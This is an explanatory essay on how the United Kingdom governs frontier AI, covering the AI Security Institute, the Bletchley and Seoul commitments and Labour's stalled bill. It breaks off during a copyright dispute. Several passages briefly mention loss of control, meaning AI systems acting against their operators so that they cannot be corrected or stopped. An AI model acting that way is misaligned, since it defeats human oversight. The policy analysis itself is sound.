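# How the United Kingdom governs frontier AI: the AI Security Institute and the dispute over a law

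## How Britain regulates AI, and the gap at the frontier

The United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence mainly through existing laws and regulators. A bank that uses AI to approve loans answers to the financial regulator, and an employer that uses it to sift job applications must follow equality and data protection law. Ministers call this context-based regulation because the rules depend on the setting in which AI is used. There is no dedicated AI regulator. Britain also has no law aimed at the most capable models, which a handful of companies build, most of them in the United States. It relies instead on the AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which tests these models with their developers' agreement but cannot compel anyone to take part.

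### Frontier AI and its risks

Those most capable models are called frontier AI. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation, defines them as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. Ministers had adopted this definition for an international summit the year before. One such model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The models that meet the definition change as the technology advances. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a law on frontier AI would need a measurable threshold to settle which models it covered.

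The risks of frontier AI differ from those of AI in everyday commercial use. A tool that scores loan applicants may have learned from incomplete or biased records, and so offer worse terms to people of one race or sex. This harm comes from a particular firm's decision about a particular person, and the law already forbids it. A regulator that acts late can still make the firm stop and put things right for the people it treated unfairly.

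Frontier AI can do harm in other ways. A model that finds and repairs faults in software can also find them for someone who wants to break in, and a model with expert knowledge of biology could help a person with little training make a weapon. Neither attacker needs a licence or a business in Britain. Harm could also occur without an attacker if operators lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against their wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The UK government touched on this in 2024 when it asked how people would interrupt AI agents, which are systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

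In all of these cases the model has the dangerous capability before anyone uses it. A successful biological attack could kill large numbers of people, and no order made afterwards would undo that. The best chance of preventing one is therefore while the model is being trained and tested, when the developer may be the only one who knows what it can do. Acting early matters even more for an open-weight model, because once the developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

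### The 2023 white paper

Context-based regulation took its present form on 29 March 2023. Michelle Donelan, who led the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, presented to Parliament the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). DSIT remained responsible for AI policy until its abolition in 2026. The white paper set out five principles for AI in every part of the economy:

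- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and those responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or create unfair outcomes in markets.
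- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for a system at each stage from development to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful outcome.

Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles, each within its own remit and existing powers, rather than creating a new body to enforce them. They argued that a dedicated AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of existing expert bodies. They also declined to label whole industries or technologies as high risk. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery poses little danger even inside critical infrastructure, and a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothing shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

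The white paper illustrates how the framework is meant to work with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The system may discriminate against groups that employers have passed over in the past. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) would work with the inspectorate for employment agencies on joint guidance. The guidance could cover what the company should disclose, how it should test for bias and how a rejected candidate could object.

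The principles have no legal force. Donelan wrote that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses", and the paper added that rigid requirements would make it harder to respond as the technology changed. It cited a warning in Sir Patrick Vallance's review that rushed regulation could stifle innovation. It also said the government needed more evidence before deciding on legislation. Industry strongly favoured this course, at least to begin with. Some regulators were less comfortable and told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for taking the principles into account.

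The UK government replied that it expected, "when parliamentary time allows", to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles. Regulators would have had to show that they had considered each principle, but could still have concluded that their sector needed no action. Ministers reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it.

The case for going without legislation is fairly strong where a regulator already has powers. A recruitment company that ignores guidance, for example, risks breaking the Equality Act 2010 or data protection law. The principles add consistency to rules that courts can already enforce. Where no such rules exist, the principles can't be enforced, and a regulator has no authority to apply them outside its remit.

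Donelan's department saw this difficulty at the time. It thought large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit because they have so many uses. But it judged specific action "premature" and feared that putting too much responsibility on developers would hamper innovation. It assigned the problem to a central government team, which would monitor risks across the economy, including those it classed as "high impact but low probability", such as biosecurity and existential risks. It also suggested a legal requirement to report models above a certain size, measured by the computing power used to train them.

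### The policy in 2026

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, its ministers kept describing the policy as their predecessors had. On 11 September 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park submitted a written question, which ministers answer on the public record. He asked what talks the government was holding with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (written answer HL3440, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wrote that Britain was committed to a "context-based regulatory approach" in which existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. On frontier AI, he pointed to the Institute's work with its foreign counterparts and did not mention any power over developers.

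The word "most" in that answer allows for exceptions. In February, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, had likewise referred to the "vast majority" of AI systems, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Frontier AI is the obvious candidate for an exception. A government spokesperson came closer to conceding this in September, saying that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient as capabilities developed, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

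Other ministers have defended the policy more bluntly. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament on 17 November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK", as quoted in *AI regulation in the UK* by the law firm Bird & Bird. She was right about much of the economy. *Part 1*, a survey of British AI regulation by the law firm RPC, reports that the competition authority has reviewed the market for AI models and outlined how businesses that use AI agents should protect consumers, and that the communications regulator, Ofcom, is applying the Online Safety Act to chatbots. This work mostly concerns products that people in Britain buy or use, and it gives no regulator the task of deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

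### A chatbot in Leeds and a model in California

Suppose a chatbot on a mortgage broker's website steers a customer into a loan she cannot afford. Mortgage advice is a regulated activity, so the broker needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and must follow its rules whether the advice comes from a person or a program. The Consumer Duty requires firms to offer services that meet their customers' needs and to communicate in a way that customers can understand. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior staff accountable for what the firm does. The FCA relies on these frameworks and plans no extra regulations for AI. It can fine the broker or withdraw its authorisation, and the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

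The answer changes if the customer asks ChatGPT instead of a broker. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI in this way are not receiving regulated advice. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) disputes this. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA, reported that around 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to recourse will not apply.

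Mills recommended a short review, within three to six months, of general-purpose models that operate outside the FCA's perimeter, the boundary around the activities it regulates. He did not ask for an immediate extension of the perimeter, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). By October the FCA was urging AI providers to make the limits of chatbot guidance clearer, EconoTimes reported in *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). So even in finance, where Britain has an experienced regulator with strong powers, context-based regulation works well when a regulated firm stands between the model and the public, but much less well otherwise.

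A company in California might be training a model that, its own tests suggest, could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computer network. No British regulator has the job of examining that model, asking for the test results or delaying its release. The FCA has no role until a financial firm uses the model, and the Information Commissioner deals with personal data. Criminal law would apply to an attacker in Britain, but only once the attack was under way.

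The gap comes mainly from the design of the British system, which regulates particular uses of AI and their users. The location of developers matters less than it seems to. The white paper proposed no new legal requirements and so did not extend the reach of British law abroad, but a developer in London would face the same absence of rules on dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the UK government acknowledged that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had "the least clear legal responsibilities", and that existing regulation covered their systems least even though they posed some of the greatest potential risk.

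Even when the harm is ordinary, the law tends not to hold the model's developer responsible. The same document gives the example of an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The supplier built the tool on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment records. A rejected candidate, Ms Smith, brings a discrimination claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the supplier. The company that trained the model would probably not be liable, even though it was best placed to find the fault.

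### Voluntary and statutory arrangements

At the frontier, Britain relies on voluntary access. A developer agrees to let the Institute examine a model and may withdraw that agreement. The government stated in 2024 that the Institute "is not a regulator". The FCA, by contrast, has statutory powers, which an Act of Parliament grants and the courts enforce. A developer can lawfully refuse to give the Institute access to a model, risking at most embarrassment or a cooler relationship with ministers, whereas a bank breaks the law if it withholds documents the FCA is entitled to demand.

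Officials can set up voluntary arrangements in weeks and change them as they learn, whereas an Act takes months or years and may lock in a poor rule. The UK government made this argument in 2024, but it also warned that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It added that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms learned to build such models. Voluntary commitments are least reliable when companies have the most to lose by keeping them, for instance when a test would delay a launch while a rival is about to release its own model.

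### How British law is made and pressed for

To make a voluntary arrangement statutory, a government has to take a bill through Parliament. It often begins with a white paper, which sets out its intentions and may invite comment but does not change the law. The 2023 white paper opened a 12-week consultation. Ministers announce their planned bills in the King's Speech, which they write and the monarch reads out at the opening of a parliamentary session. The speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, including one that would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. It contained no plans for further regulation of AI, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted, so the programme still did not include the duty on regulators that ministers had anticipated in 2023.

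A government bill is a bill introduced by a minister. Both the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords debate and amend it, and it becomes an Act when the monarch gives assent. Government bills usually pass because the government normally has a majority in the Commons and controls most of its timetable. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. Few become law without government support, but they can keep a subject under discussion and provide draft text for a later law. Hersey (2026) reported that a committee of lawmakers heard shortly before Christmas 2025 that two private member's bills in the Lords already offered the basis for a government bill on AI.

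Members who are not ministers can also press their case through debates and select committees. Lord Holmes secured a Lords debate on AI regulation on 4 June 2026. In the record published by Westminster Brief, another speaker treated rules across all sectors as certain and only their timing as in doubt. A select committee is a cross-party group of members who are not ministers. It questions witnesses, including ministers, and publishes a report with recommendations. The government is expected to reply, usually within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. The most important committee for frontier AI is the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee), chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne.

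## 2023 and 2024: the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute and the promise of binding rules

The 2023 white paper left the risks of frontier models to a monitoring team in central government. Within weeks, in April 2023, Sunak and Donelan also announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which could examine the models itself. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and many other products. The taskforce received an initial £100 million and was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

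### Recruiting from the laboratories

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report of 7 September, Hogarth wrote that in 11 weeks he had assembled researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, others from non-profit safety groups such as Redwood Research. He put the total at 150 years in a second progress report, also titled *Frontier AI Taskforce* and published on 30 October, and said that the research team had tripled. Combined experience is a crude measure of ability, but the government now had staff who knew from the inside how companies built and tested their models.

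The advisory board included specialists in AI research and national security, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hogarth also signed up outside partners such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. On the day of his first report, the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that matched its focus on the most capable systems.

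The Taskforce depended heavily on the industry it was meant to examine, for staff and above all for access to models. Sunak had announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the Taskforce's researchers deep access to their systems. The companies did so by agreement, and the Taskforce had no power to compel them.

### Understanding before legislating

Sunak explained his reasoning at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he was to host an international summit. He said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were those developing it, that even they did not always know what their models could become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, concluded that the country should not rely on "them marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used in September. He added that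 only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Testing whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon, for example, can require knowledge that states keep secret.

Sunak nevertheless said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He had a general presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He wanted the state to learn to evaluate the models first, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to do this.

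The argument is strong against detailed technical rules. In 2023 there was no settled way to measure whether a model was dangerous, and a law that prescribed a particular test might have forced companies to keep running it after it had become useless. The argument is much weaker against a duty to tell the government about a large training run, or to let officials examine a model. Ministers could have imposed either duty without understanding the technology well, and both would have helped them to understand it. Sunak's complaint about companies marking their own homework also has an implication he did not draw. If commercial pressure makes a company's own tests unreliable, it may also make the company reluctant to hand over a model that is likely to do badly in somebody else's tests.

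Labour called for duties of this kind during the summit. Peter Kyle, then its shadow science secretary, said that companies should have to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, submit to safety testing under independent oversight and keep their information secure. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) quoted him as saying that the US and the EU were leaving Sunak behind. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that Sunak was still giving too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing.

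### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration, reproduced in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Sunak had invited China despite objections, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers.

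The governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone misused them or their operators lost control of them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that the developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

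The commitments were much weaker. The governments resolved to cooperate, to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety and to keep talking, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They would build "respective risk-based policies", which left each state to choose its own according to its circumstances and law. They only encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous capabilities. No government promised to pass a law, test a model or stop a release, and the declaration has no means of enforcement.

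A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed testing separately on the second day. Ten companies and company divisions took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the result a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair, is worded more cautiously. In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments said they planned, depending on their circumstances, to invest in the ability to carry them out. No company promised to submit a particular model or to wait for the results before releasing it.

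The statement also gave each government a role in seeing that outsiders evaluated the models developed in its own country. For most of the companies present, that was the US government. Other governments kept their responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but the statement gave them no right of access to the models. Britain's role as a tester of American models therefore depended on the companies' goodwill and on its usefulness to them and to Washington.

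### A testing body without powers

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advanced quickly and unpredictably. It would evaluate advanced systems, research safety and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations would cover four areas: help for malicious users, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The work on loss of control included studying whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones.

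Donelan's department gave good reasons for having a public body test advanced models. Companies carried out most evaluations themselves, without a common standard, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. But the Institute would not certify any system as safe, because its evaluations might miss a capability or fail to show whether a safeguard worked. It would also "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If it found something alarming, it could tell the developer and ministers, but the developer would decide what to do.

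The companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the Institute. It was firmer about funding, which it planned to keep at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed that much.

Sunak's plan to build expertise first produced a working institution within a few months. Early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced models before deployment. By May it had more than 30, had published its first test results and was opening an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

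### The conditions for a law

On 6 February 2024 Donelan published the response to the white paper consultation. Sunak had asked in October how anyone could legislate for a technology they did not understand. His government now accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", and it expected all jurisdictions to want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems in time. The UK government set demanding conditions for taking that step. Ministers would consider legislation only if:

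- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- they were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they made it easy for ministers to delay a law. The third would be met only if ministers doubted that companies were keeping their promises, and much of the evidence would come from tests the same companies had agreed to. A company that quietly stopped cooperating might leave the government with less evidence for a law when it most needed one.

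The response outlined what a law could look like. It would apply to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials would decide which models to cover by combining compute, the amount of computing power used in training, with performance in tests of risky capabilities. The thresholds would change as the technology advanced. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in a set way or meet corporate governance standards.

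Donelan's department left the hardest choices open. It asked at what stage a developer might need to pause work on a model, whether certain capabilities should lead to controls on open release, and what new powers regulators would need and how they would enforce the rules. It promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* reports persistent rumours that ministers were already working on legislation to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. Ministers lost office before introducing any.

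### The Seoul commitments

The voluntary commitments became more specific at the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. On 21 May the two governments announced that 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The list extended beyond Britain's usual partners, since Zhipu.ai is Chinese and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates.

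Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company would manage severe risks. The full text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes how a framework should work. The company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It assesses the model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close the model is to a threshold. It explains which protections it will use to keep risks below the thresholds. If no protection would be enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

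A company might decide, for example, not to accept a model that gave a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that its new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse those requests, and check that they worked. If users could still bypass them, it would have to keep the model off the market.

This was a much stronger promise than anything in the Bletchley documents, but the companies still made the important judgements. Each would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decide whether a model had crossed one. It could withhold information from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit to society. It could also change its approach if it publicly explained why.

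These terms made disputes over compliance hard to settle, because the commitments named no one to decide them. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time, but the company and its critics could disagree indefinitely over whether its thresholds were strict enough or whether it had tested a model honestly against them. The companies also started from uneven positions. All seven that Donelan had written to before Bletchley had published safety policies. Yet METR's *Common Elements*, a comparison by the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, found only three developers whose published policies contained the main elements of the Seoul text: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

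Doubts about the companies' promise surfaced at once. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* asked in its headline whether they would stick to it. Later that year, RPC's *The UK's new AI Bill* noted that companies could depart from voluntary commitments if it was in their commercial interest. In the UK government's own announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the commitments as an important step but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

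Governments promised less than the companies did. The same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul. On the second day, ministers set a goal of developing proposals on severe risks in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### Labour's manifesto and the King's Speech

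Before the general election of 4 July 2024, Labour promised to make AI safe by "introducing binding regulation" on the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The pledge appeared in *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of its manifesto, alongside plans for data centres and faster regulatory approvals. The same sentence included a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The chapter does not specify what the companies would have to do. Kyle had been more specific in February, when he proposed a statutory code that would legally require AI companies to share their test results, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

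On 17 July 2024 the King announced that the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" people developing the most powerful AI models (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024).

The target is much the same as in the manifesto, but the promise is weaker. "Introducing" has become "seek to establish", and "binding regulation" has become "requirements". The second change matters less than the first, because requirements in legislation would normally bind. Seeking to establish appropriate legislation does not commit the government to introducing a bill that year, and it could still be deciding what is appropriate when the session ends. The official text supports this reading, since the preceding sentence, on workers' rights, names an Employment Rights Bill in brackets, while the sentence on AI names no bill.

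Observers noticed on the day that the King's Speech had stopped short of an AI bill. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected one. UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) said that the wording did not explicitly commit the government to introducing a bill but left a path to legislation. According to Bird & Bird, the background notes did not explain what the law would contain.

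### What Peter Kyle promised

Soon after becoming Technology Secretary, Kyle assured technology firms that the legislation would not become a "Christmas tree bill", one to which MPs attach every measure they want, Computing reported. It would make the voluntary agreements with leading developers legally binding. It would also turn the Institute, then a directorate of DSIT, into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

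Kyle repeated the plan at a *Financial Times* conference on 6 November. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the change in the Institute's status would give it "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reproduced part of the newspaper's report, and Tech Monitor both reported that he meant to legislate within the next year. But Slashdot said MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which can last five years, while Tech Monitor said they would see it in the current parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year.

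On 21 November a minister told the House of Lords that the law would put the Institute "on a statutory footing", according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). An Act would make the Institute harder to abolish and could protect it from pressure by ministers, but it would not necessarily let the Institute demand a model from a developer. The government's aim seems modest. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that ministers, replying to a Commons committee, agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation but said that statutory status would strengthen the Institute's role in voluntary collaboration with developers.

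Kyle also told lawmakers in early December that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing once the code became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). Making the code law would still have mattered, because companies could no longer have walked away from it. How much it mattered would have depended on the drafting. If Parliament had required each company to follow its own safety framework, a company with vague thresholds would have had little to fear. A workable bill would have had to specify who judged the thresholds and what happened to a developer that crossed them, and Kyle had answered neither question in public.

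### The position at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024 Britain had an Institute with a growing technical staff and experience of testing models before release. Britain had also helped produce a declaration agreed by 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, which New Zealand joined in October, and had secured safety commitments from 16 companies, whose frameworks were due within weeks. All of this rested on agreement, and the Institute, still part of DSIT, had no statutory powers.

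Labour had promised to make the commitments binding and to establish the Institute in law, but it had not introduced a bill or published the consultation that was meant to come first. RPC had expected the consultation before the end of the year. On 15 January 2025 the DSIT minister Feryal Clark still described the binding requirements as an "intention" in a written answer to Parliament.

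## 2025: a new name for the Institute, closer ties with Washington and a delayed bill

On 13 January 2025, two days before Clark's answer, ministers published DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report that Kyle had commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford. They accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations. In the formal reply, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), the department promised to consult on legislation to protect the country from "critical risks" posed by the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said again that it intended to make the Institute a statutory body. The reply gave a delivery date of spring 2025, which the department missed.

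### The case for growth

Clifford focused mainly on economic growth. He cited an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030 through more innovative and productive workplaces. He wanted more data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for research and much faster adoption of AI in public services. He also wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", by becoming the best state partner for companies building frontier AI and having leading companies of its own.

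Nobody could say how far the technology would advance, but Clifford concluded that investing too little was a greater risk than investing too much. He reasoned that Britain would still benefit from the computers it had bought and the people it had trained if progress slowed, whereas people in other countries would decide how the most important systems worked if progress continued and Britain had not invested. Keir Starmer, the Prime Minister, endorsed the plan in a foreword to the government's reply.

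None of this required ministers to drop the bill. Clifford called Britain's light regulation "a source of strength", but he also wrote that the government needed to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He insisted that any such regulation preserve the trust and collaboration the Institute had built up. That is a sensible aim, but it gives the companies some influence over the law, because they can say that any duty they dislike would damage trust.

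The £400 billion would come from businesses and public bodies using AI. A law confined to a handful of developers would not affect most of them directly, but it could do so indirectly if those developers kept their best models out of Britain or built their data centres elsewhere. Starmer's government had reason to worry about this, because it was largely counting on American investment for AI-led growth, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Donald Trump returned to the White House a week after Clifford's plan came out, and his administration soon made clear that it disliked foreign technology regulation.

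### The Paris refusal

The third international AI summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including France, China and India, signed its final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain, which had started the series at Bletchley, refused to sign, and so did the United States.

The UK government first explained its refusal to sign the declaration in a short statement citing national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson later said that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. But the government thought the text lacked "practical clarity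 on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security.

The Americans objected instead to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, CSIS reported. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". President Emmanuel Macron, who closed the summit after Vance had left, agreed about cutting red tape but argued that people would not trust AI without regulation, DW reported.

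Many observers nevertheless suspected that Britain was following Washington. Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", and Silicon UK quoted a government source who denied that Britain was trying to curry favour. The fact-checking charity Full Fact complained in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged British credibility.

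The official reasons are believable. Britain had put catastrophic misuse and loss of control at the centre of the Bletchley declaration, and a government with those priorities could reasonably find the Paris text weak. But refusing to sign did not strengthen the text, and it spared Starmer a public disagreement with a new American president. Ministers may well have considered both the weakness of the text and the risk of that disagreement.

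### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also set up a team in the Institute on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

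The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", both of which had been in its remit. It continued its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks, and Hogarth remained its chair. He said the Institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work "won't change".

Kyle was right about most of the technical programme but less convincing about the whole of it, because the government had listed harm to society among the Institute's four testing areas in 2023. eWeek contrasted the narrower remit with the original aim to "explore all the risks".

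Ten days later Kyle explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias in other ways, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Supporting such projects is different from examining a frontier model for bias before its release, and Kyle did not say in the letter who would take over that task.

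The letter also showed that the Institute would still study loss of control, which the press release had not mentioned. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" such risks. He had also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether open or closed. The Institute can download an open-weight model without permission, but the renaming gave it no new power to demand access to a closed one.

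Critics were more worried about the defence connection. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards the use of frontier AI by its armed forces and security services. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that the systems had weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Kyle described a narrower partnership, in which the laboratory's scientists helped to assess whether models had knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Checking whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is very different from using it for military purposes, and the announcement fits Kyle's account better.

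On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Institute tests. The company would share ideas on using AI in public services, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that government agencies would use its chatbot, Claude. The government planned to seek similar agreements with other leading developers. This approach followed Clifford's advice to become a good partner to such companies, but it also gave ministers another reason to avoid quarrelling with them over compulsory testing.

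### The short bill stalls

At the start of 2025, ministers had a narrow bill that would have required companies to give their models to the Institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Without it, developers could refuse. By early March, lawyers did not expect the bill until the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025).

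TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. This is the best-known explanation for the delay, and *Computing* also blamed fear of an American backlash. Onwurah was among those who voiced concern about the delay.

The story is plausible, since most of the companies the bill would have covered were American and Vance had just attacked regulation in front of world leaders. But it rests on unnamed sources, and Lewis Silkin and TechRepublic both took it from the same newspaper, so their reports do not independently confirm it. Kyle also had yet to explain how the law would enforce the companies' safety thresholds, which alone might have delayed the bill.

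### The copyright fight

A dispute over copyright then overtook the bill. Developers train their models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Clifford had called for reform of the rules on this use, arguing that legal uncertainty was holding back both AI companies and the creative industries. Ministers opened a consultation, and their preferred option would let developers use protected work unless its owner had opted out. Many writers, musicians and publishers objected that this put the burden on copyright owners when it should fall on developers.

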